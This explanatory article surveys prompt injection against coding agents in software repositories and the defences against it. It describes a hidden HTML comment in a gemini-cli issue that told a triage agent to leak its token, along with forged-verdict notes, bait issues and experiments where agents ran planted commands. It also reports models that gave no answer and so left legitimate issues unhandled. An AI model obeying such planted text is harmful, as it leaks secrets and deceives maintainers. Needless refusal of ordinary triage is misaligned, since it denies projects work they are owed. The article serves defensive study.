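# Repository hygiene against injected instructions in AI-assisted software projects

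## How text in a repository becomes an instruction to a coding agent

Repository hygiene is the set of habits a software project uses to keep planted instructions away from coding agents, or to make those instructions harmless. Coding agents are AI models that read a software project and can edit files, run commands or post comments in it. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. A coding agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and much of what it reads in a project is also ordinary language, so a stranger who can place a sentence where the agent will read it has some chance of instructing the agent. An injected instruction is text planted to make an agent act against the interests of the people it works for.

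The habits fall under three main practices. Maintainers, the people who run a project, review comments and any text that the project's web pages do not display. They restrict who can change the agent configuration (the files, settings, plugins and tool connections that govern what an agent does). They also pin documentation and plugins to exact versions that somebody has reviewed, so that later changes are not adopted automatically.

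A repository holds a project's files and a history of changes to them, each recorded as a commit. Git, which keeps this history for most projects, names every commit by a hash, a string of letters and digits computed from the commit's content, so each hash identifies one exact version of the files. An outsider, someone without permission to write to the repository, can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer may review and merge. An issue is a discussion thread attached to the project, typically a bug report or feature request, and on most public projects anyone with an account can open one. Hosting platforms such as GitHub run automated workflows, which are jobs triggered by events in the repository, such as the opening of an issue.

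Many projects now put agents inside those workflows. Nakibly and Babo (2026) sort the agents on GitHub by task in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* Triage agents label new issues and look for duplicates, while review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. Other agents run during the automated tests of each change, with access to a command shell and often the workflow's passwords. Still others write code, in a developer's editor or on a cloud machine after someone assigns them an issue. Agents of every kind commonly hold a token, a credential that lets them act on the repository, and any account can often trigger an event that starts them.

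### How an agent assembles its context

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the program around it has to send all the text the model needs, called the context, each time. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes this process using Ark, a deliberately small agent for teaching and research. Each request from Ark contains a system prompt (the standing rules from the agent's developers), the user's task, the contents of the project's AGENTS.md file, if it has one, a summary of the work so far, and the results of the last four steps. The model replies with the name of a tool, such as one that reads a file or searches for a phrase. Ark runs the tool, adds the output to the next request, and repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

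Commercial agents work in much the same way, with more layers. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) lists what Codex places before the user's request: a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing settings from the user, instructions collected from several places, and a description of the working directory. Each item has a role, and the roles rank, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. The collected instructions have the same role as the user's typed request.

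In Bolin's example, a person asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README. At the model's request, Codex prints the file and appends the output to the prompt. Each new prompt repeats the old one exactly and adds to it, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation, until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Until then, an instruction hidden in the README would remain in the prompt at every later step, including steps that don't need the file.

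Source code enters the context the same way. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that they rely on simple ways to find material, chiefly text search, file-name patterns and the automatic loading of instruction files. Text search returns comments as well as working code, so a comment can reach the model even though it has no effect when the program runs.

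A coding agent loads instruction files as standing guidance, whatever the task. These files include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and .cursorrules for the code editor Cursor. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, the agent starts every session by loading CLAUDE.md from the folder where the user launched it and from every folder above. It loads other CLAUDE.md files from subfolders when it reads files there. Claude Code joins all these files together, and none replaces another. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, such as the README, and those can import more, to a depth of four. The guidance that reaches the model may therefore be much longer than the one file a maintainer remembers writing. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time an import leads outside the working folder, which Anthropic says is because of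 the risk from "files other people commit to a shared project".

*Agent READMEs*, a 2025 survey of agent instruction files, found an overview of the system in about half of them and details of how to write the code in 71%, but guidance on security in only 14.5%. In the experiments of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents that had an instruction file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and made more use of the project's own tools, although the overviews did little to help them find their way around. The experiments did not test hostile instructions, but they show that an instruction file changes what an agent does, which gives attackers a reason to want to write in it. The influence has limits. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and the model may fail to follow them.

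### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a carelessly written program runs them. They prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and the user's request and a stranger's bug report are both part of that text.

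David C prefers a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges can induce to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The practical advice is therefore to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and to distrust any product marketed as stopping it.

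Developers label the parts of a prompt, as the roles in Codex show, and train models to give some labels more weight than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, along with delimiters and written warnings, as useful but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text, and found that the text's style outweighed its label. A web page written like a user's request registered largely as one. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% of the time where it was strongest. Labels and training make attacks less likely to succeed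 but don't guarantee protection, and models differ greatly in how well they resist.

Planted text can make a chatbot give a bad answer, which the user can discard, but it can make a coding agent take action. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens. A developer asks for something routine, such as tidying up the code. The agent reads the project's files for guidance and finds a sentence that presents an extra command as a normal step before the work. It treats this as a project requirement and runs the command with the developer's own permissions. The sentence need not contain malicious code or even sound hostile. Many developers let their agents run commands without asking, in which case nobody sees the command before it takes effect.

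Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence submitted for translation could override the request to translate it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker leaves in material a model will later retrieve. The paper identified code imported from repositories as one route for these attacks.

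### Who writes the text, and whose agent reads it

How dangerous a piece of text is depends on who can write it and whose agent will read it. Nakibly and Babo contrast READMEs with issues, pull requests and comments in these terms. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) catalogues other places where injected text can sit, including instruction files, code comments, package manifests (the lists of outside software a project needs) and documentation on other sites. The table extends the contrast to the most important of these.

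| Surface | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it | When the text reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | The project's maintainers | Mainly visitors' agents | When the agent opens the file, or an instruction file imports it |
| Issues, pull request descriptions and comments | Anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents | Often at once, through an automated workflow |
| Instruction files | People with write access, and outsiders whose pull requests they merge | The agents of everyone who works in a copy of the project | Usually at the start of a session, before any task |
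| Code comments | Whoever wrote the code, including outside contributors and the authors of borrowed code | The agents of maintainers, contributors and visitors | When the agent reads the file or a search returns the line |
| External documentation | Whoever controls the other site | The agent of anyone whose task leads there | When the agent fetches the page, which may have changed since the last visit |

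A hostile README harms people who use the project, such as a developer who has asked an agent to build a library into another program. Planting one requires a maintainer willing to attack those users, or an intruder with a maintainer's access. An attack through an issue targets the project itself. The attacker needs only an account, and the project's own agent, which may hold credentials for the repository, reads the issue. Nakibly and Babo therefore expected most attacks to be in issues and pull requests, and most of the few they found were there.

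Instruction files reach more agents than any other file in the project, and agents receive them as guidance. They look safer by comparison because an outsider cannot change one without a maintainer's consent, but a developer who clones an unfamiliar repository also copies instruction files written by strangers. Developers also import such files from public collections, as Liu and colleagues point out. Text can also pass from one tool's instruction file into another's. When a user asks Claude Code to generate a CLAUDE.md, it reads any existing rules for Cursor or GitHub Copilot and includes the relevant parts.

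A pull request can expose an agent to any of this material before a maintainer has approved it. The request may contain new code comments or a changed instruction file, and a review agent that works from the proposed version will read them. External documentation can change after a maintainer has reviewed it, because the page's owner can rewrite it without leaving a commit in the project's history. Pinning is meant to keep the agent on the version that was reviewed.

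The same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on these two positions. A project can configure its own triage agent by telling it to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack by whether the text tries to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project it works for, regardless of the wording. For someone reviewing a project, who wrote a line can matter as much as what it says.

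### Issue 28575 of gemini-cli

On 29 July 2026, someone opened issue 28575 in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the public repository for Google's Gemini CLI and one of the most popular projects on GitHub. To a maintainer, it looked like an ordinary bug report about the program crashing on startup if the user's access key contained special characters.

The project uses an agent to check new issues for duplicates. Like most agents on GitHub, it receives the raw text of an issue, whereas a person sees a formatted page. That page omits some of the raw text, including HTML comments, which are notes that web pages can contain without displaying. Nakibly and Babo write that the maintainer and the agent "read two different documents", because the attack was in an HTML comment in the report that only the agent received.

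In the hidden comment, the attacker addressed the duplicate-checking agent by its function, invented a maintenance mode, and declared that the agent's only task was to run a command with its shell tool. The command would have encoded the workflow's token and copied it into a variable that later steps could read. GitHub blanks out secrets it recognises in a workflow's logs, and the encoding would have kept it from recognising the token. The variable's name resembled the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed or posted the variable would have made the token public.

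The hidden comment used the real name of the agent's shell tool. The attacker could have learned that name only from the project's workflow definitions, which anyone can read in a public repository. Another issue from the same day, number 28574, contained hidden text meant to forge the verdict of a triage agent in the same project.

Nakibly and Babo later gave the text of issue 28575 to five current models, each acting as a triage agent with simulated tools, and none of them ran the command. This result is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it does not show what the project's own agent would have done, because they used a short generic prompt and looked at only one response from each model.

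Of the three hygiene practices, only review could have caught this attack, and only if the reviewer read the issue's raw text. The attacker changed no file in the repository, so a rule about who may edit the agent configuration would have made no difference, and there was no outside document to pin. A maintainer who read the page on GitHub, however carefully, would have seen only a plausible bug report. Software that removed HTML comments from outsiders' posts before the agent received them would have made checking the raw text for them unnecessary. Closing the issue would not have helped, because agents can still read the text of closed issues on GitHub. Issue 28575 was still online with its hidden comment intact when Nakibly and Babo looked again on 10 November 2026, more than three months after the attacker posted it.

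## Three views of what repository hygiene is for

People who agree on what happened in issue 28575 can still draw different lessons from it. One maintainer might conclude that the project should check the raw text of issues as carefully as it checks code. Another might say that an agent looking for duplicates should never have held a valuable token. A third might point out that none of five current models ran the hidden command, and ask how much time a project should spend on attacks that fail. These are the text-as-code, containment and cost-benefit views of repository hygiene. Few people hold any of them in pure form, but each leads a project to spend its time differently.

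### Text that steers an agent is code

Most projects would review a stranger's change to the script that builds their software before accepting it. Supporters of the text-as-code view want the same protection for instruction files, because a sentence in one can set off the same actions as a line in the script. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises projects in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to treat these files as "security-critical configuration".

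OWASP values repository hygiene mainly because injected instructions can persist. A hostile line in an instruction file affects every session until someone removes it, whereas a hostile comment affects only the agents that read it. OWASP therefore recommends that a person explicitly approve each change to an instruction file, with as much scrutiny as a change to the automated workflows, and that an automated check flag every pull request that touches one. A developer should also approve any change the agent proposes to its own instruction file. Otherwise an agent that had obeyed one injected instruction could write it into the file, where it would affect every later session.

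The same reasoning applies to tools. Many agents use outside tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, and they read the descriptions that each server supplies of its tools. The server's owner can change a description after a developer has approved it. OWASP recommends a form of pinning, in which the developer keeps a snapshot of the approved description and compares later versions with it.

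Red Hat, the open-source software company, made a fuller case in August 2026 in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, a guide by Benjamin Kapner. A plug-in is a package that adds abilities to an agent. It may contain scripts, connections to MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically, for example at the start of each session) and skill files (written instructions that join the model's context). All of this runs with the user's permissions. Kapner describes a marketplace with no central vetting, where reinstalling a plug-in fetches whatever is then on the project's main branch. The user approves the installation but does not separately approve the script that a skill calls or the server that the script contacts.

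Kapner concludes that "plug-in security is really repository security". An attacker must usually first get malicious material into the branch from which people install. If nobody can change that branch alone, stealing one maintainer's account is not enough to change it. The guide therefore recommends blocking direct changes to the main branch and naming code owners, who must approve any change to particular files. It also recommends a second reviewer for the most sensitive files and no exemption for administrators, since an attacker would target the exempt account. It advises users to install from a tag, a name attached to one commit, that the maintainers have locked so that nobody can move it to another commit.

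Software can scan code for leaked passwords and dangerous functions, but it cannot reliably judge prose. Kapner says skill files have "no automated defense" and imagines a 200-line file that is sensible except for three lines that send the user's credentials to an attacker. A reviewer would catch those lines by asking why the stated task needs credentials.

Red Hat's guide supports this worry with a case that the firm Pluto Security disclosed. Hookify, a plug-in in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from whatever project the user had open and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Pluto Security tried five hostile texts written to look like ordinary project conventions. All five made Claude Opus 4.6 leak secrets, and the model flagged none of them. Anthropic closed the report, saying the behavior was as designed because a user who chooses to trust a folder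 also trusts the instructions in it. If so, users are protected only if somebody has read those instructions first, as the text-as-code view requires.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) gives a more literal reason to call these files code. Skills for Claude Code can include commands that run before the model receives the skill, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction could not stop them.

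### Some injected text will always get through

Supporters of containment start from David C's point that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. They prefer to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed in instructing the agent, and to limit the harm the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes data theft to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A coding agent often has all three, through private source code, strangers' issues and a network connection. Without the connection, the agent might still obey a hostile issue, but it could not send the data out.

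Willison's example is an early flaw in GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three ingredients in one tool. An agent using the server could read an attacker's issue in a public repository, fetch material from the user's private repositories, and publish that material in a pull request.

Willison distrusts filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly and keep trying. Vendors advertise products that stop 95% of attacks, a rate Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. In posts that Willison tags "lethal-trifecta", the usual advice is to block the ways data can be sent out, since this tends to reduce usefulness the least. Willison praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT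 can make and does not try to keep injected instructions out. Fixed rules enforce the limit, rather than a second AI model that an attacker could fool.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants a coding agent to insert a flaw into the software doesn't need private data or a way to send it out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, covers more because its third ingredient is the ability to make changes or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised.

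Nakibly and Babo apply similar reasoning to agents that read issues. An agent that labels issues must be able to read them and add labels, but it doesn't need to push code, edit workflows or merge pull requests, and it often doesn't need a command shell. They advise projects to keep secrets away from any job that an outsider's issue can start. They also warn against relying on a model's verdict alone for a security check, because an outsider may have influenced the verdict. If gemini-cli's duplicate-checking agent had had no shell or valuable token, the hidden comment in issue 28575 could not have caused it to run shell commands or leak credentials.

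They still advise projects to remove hidden text written by outsiders before an agent receives it, but to keep hidden text from members and the project's own bots. Many projects now coordinate their agents through hidden markers in issues and comments, and a filter that deleted all hidden text would break this coordination. Anyone who can comment can copy a marker, so an agent should check who posted it before acting on it.

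Experiments give another reason not to rely on the agent's own vigilance. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing scripts in the build and test files of 20 real projects, then gave coding agents ordinary tasks. Written security rules made the agents warn users more often but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run. They therefore recommend controls outside the model, such as software that stops the agent as soon as it raises an alert.

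Zhu and colleagues also found that the success of attacks depended heavily on the task. Attacks on Codex succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked it to run the tests, against 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. Agents told to run tests tended to execute the test files without inspecting them. Since checking every action thoroughly would be slow, they propose light checks for routine edits and a stronger review of configuration and test files before anything runs them. Their attacks used malicious code rather than persuasive prose, and their agents worked without asking permission, so the results provide little evidence about injected sentences or supervised agents.

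### Each precaution must justify its delay

The parts of the cost-benefit view are familiar, but nobody prominent seems to have argued publicly that projects should drop code owners or pins because attacks are rare. The view is still worth setting out because busy maintainers may act on it without writing it down.

Suppose a share *p* of the contributions to a project carry an attack, a share *s* of those attacks would succeed, and a precaution would stop a share *r* of the successful ones. If each success would cost the project *L*, the precaution saves an average of *p* × *s* × *r* × *L* per contribution. It is worthwhile only if that saving exceeds *c*, the cost of the delay it adds to each contribution. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. At that rate, even if every attack would succeed without the precaution and the precaution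 stopped them all, a check costing one dollar of somebody's time per contribution would be worthwhile only if the average successful attack did more than $3.3 million of damage. Strong models resist most known attacks, which raises that figure further.

The calculation is useful mainly for showing where it can go wrong. The rate counts only hidden text and is an average over all of GitHub, but attackers pick their targets. Projects of six large vendors received 44% of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found. A maintainer who counts only the project's own losses would also miss the possible damage to everyone who installs the software. Finally, *c* varies enormously. A rule that only code owners may approve changes to AGENTS.md delays very few pull requests, and removing an unnecessary token from a triage agent takes some effort once.

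The closest thing to a public defence of this view comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and concerns a different precaution. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) argues for replacing most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a separate model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Users had been approving 97% of requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many had stopped reading them. In a controlled study, paid testers refused plainly dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that human approval becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

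Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts in a commissioned test succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", but added that auto mode does not catch everything.

This evidence is a strong argument against constant approval requests but a much weaker one against reviewing instruction files. A developer may face hundreds of requests in a day but only a few changes to AGENTS.md in a month. In Anthropic's own figures, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests for individual actions, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions.

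The Claude Code team's practices come closer to the cost-benefit view. Wu and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, told Willison that people once reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team switched parts of the code to automated review as it proved able to catch all the problems there. Code owners still approve every change to the system prompt and the most critical parts of the product.

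### Where the views agree

OWASP would agree with that last exception, and the views overlap elsewhere too. OWASP recommends sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) and credentials that expire when a task ends. Zhu and colleagues want configuration files checked before use. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every step. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Nakibly and Babo say that prompt injection on GitHub is not yet widespread but is more than theoretical. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a project should do first and what it can leave out.

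### The questions that divide them

The cost-benefit view holds only if attacks remain unlikely to occur and unlikely to succeed as attackers adapt. After Anthropic published its results, Willison asked for independent confirmation and described an attack that might defeat any classifier. In this attack, the documentation for an outside package tells the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The instruction looks ordinary, but the helper is malicious. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had got malware past auto mode, although this was not a classic injection, because the model had not followed instructions planted on a website.

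The text-as-code view depends on reviewers noticing attacks. Someone who reads only the displayed page won't see HTML comments, and someone who reads everything might still miss Kapner's three bad lines in 200. If reviewers miss most attacks, requiring their approval adds delay but little safety.

Control over configuration and pins can fail in practice. A code-owner rule protects only the files it covers, and only while nobody can bypass it. A plug-in may also depend on an MCP server outside the repository, and the server's owner can change what it returns without a commit for anyone to review.

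However well a project guards its own files, it remains exposed through triage agents, which have to read strangers' issues. Containment leaves a gap too, because an agent that writes code must be able to change code, and an injected instruction could misuse that ability without any extra permissions.

Both compulsory review and containment have drawbacks. Kapner admits that review can feel like "a ceremony" on a small project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said that Lockdown Mode gives up some functionality and is "not meant for everyone".

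## How often attacks occur and which models obey them

Whether a precaution is worth the delay it causes depends largely on how often attacks occur and how often agents obey them. The best evidence on frequency is Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 census of GitHub. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of this material was a complete set of the public issues and pull requests opened from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, and reached back to August 2025. They also searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

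Language models narrowed the hidden text down to a few thousand candidates, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed 2,281 cases in 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

| Use of hidden text | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration: a project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that the project's other agents leave it alone |
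| Content override: the author steers what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Defensive text: a project restricts or exposes agents | 345 | 15% | A template tells contributors' agents not to edit the section meant for a person |
| Attack: the author turns somebody else's agent against its owner | 43 | 2% | A false note tells a triage agent that an issue has already passed review |

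Insiders and the projects' own bots wrote about 97% of the orchestration messages. Content override is also mostly harmless, although 6% of it was promotion. One project asked all agents to add an advertisement to the files they created, even in other people's projects. Traps meant to expose agents, such as a request to add robot emojis to a pull request's title, were only 4% of the defensive text that Nakibly and Babo classified in detail.

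Hidden text addressed to agents was rare in READMEs too, but more common than in issues, pull requests and comments. Nakibly and Babo found such text in 107 of the two million READMEs, or about 54 per million, and attacks in four. The four contained only two different texts, each found in one repository and a renamed copy of it. One told any language model reading it to buy "BETA tokens", and the other told agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation. The researchers also searched 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026, in case attackers preferred obscure new projects, and found no attacks.

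All these totals are lower bounds, including the figure of one in 3.3 million for issues, pull requests and comments. Nakibly and Babo did not count instructions in visible text, source code or commit messages. They also did not count those in instruction files, so the totals do not measure how often attackers tamper with such files. GH Archive captures only a small part of GitHub's recent activity, so the census covers few of the comments, and the models that screened the text may have missed some cases.

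Some of the 43 attacks may have come from people who meant no harm. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several of the targeted projects pay rewards for reported flaws. The typical attacker's account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled, harmless probes, but counted the six that used these services because the services can also receive real secrets.

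### What the attackers wanted

The most common goal, in 19 of the 43 attacks, was to steal secrets such as the token in issue 28575. In another 16, the attacker wanted the agent to do an extra task. Eleven of these were bait issues that one account filed in its own repositories on a single day in June. They required agents to star all of the account's projects and follow the account before fixing anything.

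A more worrying side task appeared in Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Its owner has a coding agent build features that players request. One player asked for a new command that would also award them a million points, and told the agent to keep the award secret during review. The request used no technical trick and would have worked on any agent that treated a player's wishes as a specification.

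The other eight attackers tried to forge an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework project, a hidden note told the triage agent that somebody had already reviewed the issue and that the agent must let it through. In a Microsoft Azure project, three issues imitated a triage agent's instructions to change the labels on a pull request and conceal the change.

Outside the bait issues, most attackers seem to have chosen their targets deliberately. Three quarters of the remaining 32 attacks addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually its triage agent. Nineteen of the 32 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine, including issue 28575, named the agent's real tools or output fields.

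Hidden text addressed to agents became more common between June and September 2026, but attacks showed no clear trend. The rate of all such text rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because more projects were coordinating their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Without the eleven bait issues, June had 4 attacks, the same as September, even though people opened 55% more issues and pull requests in September. With so few attacks, a single busy attacker could change the trend.

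Maintainers rarely removed an attack. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared, but seven of them were bait issues whose author had deleted the repositories. Among the projects attacked by outsiders, only Microsoft's wassette had removed the item.

### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether these attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with a short generic prompt and simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which tools the model tried to use in a single response, but did not execute the tool calls.

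They then repeated every test with the HTML comments removed. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the attacker's action with the comments present but not with them removed. This excluded actions the model took anyway as part of ordinary work, such as listing the files in a folder.

Four of the five models obeyed none of the attacks. Luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed eight (19%), one of them only in part. In one case it contacted the attacker's server and printed environment variables, which in a real workflow can include passwords. In four others it applied the labels the attacker wanted.

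Seven of Luna's eight failures were among the 17 attacks on triage agents, a failure rate of 41% for that group. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Luna obeyed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, probably because triage agents normally add labels, so forging a verdict requires no unusual action.

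Opus and Sonnet resisted some attacks by returning no answer at all, Opus on 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet on 16. This blocked the attack but also left the issue without a label or the pull request without a review. With the hidden text removed, Opus still failed to answer six items and Sonnet four, apparently because of something in the visible text. If an agent like this also read comments, a stranger could stop it from handling someone else's issue by hiding hostile text in a reply.

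Haiku did better. It obeyed no injected instructions, left only one item unanswered, and pointed out the injection in 12. Terra also obeyed none, but it mentioned the injection only three times, so a maintainer relying on its warnings would have learned of very few attacks.

The replay is limited because it used single responses and generic prompts. The researchers judged attacks that needed several steps on the first step alone, and the real projects may run older models or have extra defenses. A model may also have resisted all 43 attacks partly by luck. The bait issues were not independent of one another, but even if all the attacks had been, a model that truly fails nearly 7% of the time would have a 5% chance of resisting all 43.

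### Experiments in which agents usually obeyed

Two studies of files that agents treat as guidance produced far higher numbers. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction files with a framework called AIShellJack. The researchers took five instruction files from a popular public collection, matched each with a real project, and inserted one of 314 hostile instructions to perform an action from Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands that security teams use to imitate attackers. They described the action in neutral technical language and presented it as a mandatory first step for debugging. They then asked the agent to reorganise the project's code according to the instruction file, and let it run commands without approval.

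The study's often-quoted range of 41% to 84% combines a comparison across projects with a comparison across coding tools and models. When Cursor chose its own model, the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the agent carried out the injected instruction) was between 66.9% and 84.1%, depending on the project. The researchers also tested specific models on one of those projects. In GitHub Copilot, the rate was 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet. In Cursor, it was 69.1% with Claude and either 73.9% or 76.8% with Gemini (different parts of the paper give different figures).

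Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if the agent completed only part of the action, but in a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the successes were complete. The actions also varied in seriousness. Agents obeyed 91% of the instructions to explore the system, some of which only required listing environment variables, but only 56% of the instructions to send data out.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, ran a similar experiment with skill files. They had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of 471 commands from the same library, which produced 2,826 skill files. Every file told the agent to run its command as a "preflight" check before starting work. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app, telling them to look through the project for available skills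 and carry out the necessary steps without stopping for input.

The researchers counted the attack as successful in about 96% of runs with Gemini CLI, which used Gemini 3 Flash, and in 72% to 74% of runs with Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba. They counted a run as a success even if the agent only wrote that it would run the command. They confirmed that a command had run in only one of 5,629 cases, which they attribute to the two-minute limit on each run and a restrictive test environment rather than to the agents' caution. They may be right, but this means the study measured the agents' willingness to obey, not damage.

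The result for Qwen Code is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Three AI judges read the records of each run. One judged that the attack succeeded in 22% of Qwen Code's runs, while another put the figure at 95%. A member of the team then read a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' verdicts, which led to an estimate of 71%. The study's clearest finding is that the agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of all runs. Most failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the instruction or moved on to the web app without committing to it.

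| | Nakibly and Babo | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text was | Issues and pull requests | Instruction files | Skill files |
| Who wrote it | Real attackers | The researchers | The researchers, using six models |
| Models | Five from 2026 | Models available in May 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
| Human approval of commands | None, but all tools were simulated | None | None |
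| What counted as success | The model tried to take the attacker's action | The agent ran at least part of the action | The agent wrote that it would run the command, or ran it |
| Success rate | 0% for four models, 19% for one | 41% to 84% | 72% to 96% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies differ in too many ways at once for anyone to say how much each difference contributes. Some comparisons within them help, however.

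The surface probably matters a great deal. An instruction file exists to tell an agent how to work, and in both experiments the user's request pointed the agent to the project's guidance, so an agent that followed the file was working as designed. An issue has no such authority, and a command to print passwords is unrelated to labelling a bug report. Pluto Security's test of the Hookify plug-in supports this explanation, since hostile texts that arrived through a trusted channel fooled a strong model every time.

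Outsiders can sometimes get instructions into the files an agent trusts. *GitInject* (2026) describes eleven attacks on live GitHub workflows that used models from four providers. It identifies injection through configuration files as the central weakness, because "unmerged attacker content becomes operator-level guidance". An agent may thus give the instruction file in an outsider's pull request the same weight as the project's own.

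Newer models probably also explain part of the gap, but some newer models still obey attacks. Luna and Terra belong to the same generation, yet one obeyed eight attacks and the other none. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the models in AIShellJack and obeyed attacks at the highest rate of all. The program running the model also affects how often it obeys. Given the same project and hostile instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed 69% of the instructions in Cursor and 52% in Copilot.

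An attack's wording can strongly affect whether it succeeds. Liu and colleagues took 20 of their instructions and varied the text around them. With the full wording, 15 succeeded, and with only the heading that called the action mandatory, 17 did. With that heading removed and the mention of debugging kept, none succeeded. Changing the user's request had little effect, as every version produced between 15 and 19 successes. The attackers on GitHub wrote their own texts, some of them crude, so the replay measured their skill as well as the models' resistance, and better-written attacks might have succeeded more often against the same models.

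Nobody approved individual actions in any of the three studies, so human approval does not explain the gap. Approval does matter when applying the results, because a developer who reads each command before allowing it could stop many of these attacks. In a further test, however, Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the hostile command into the project's source code, and the resulting file contained it in 277 of 314 cases. A developer who had blocked the agent from running commands might still set off the attack later by running the program themselves.

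### Attackers who adapt

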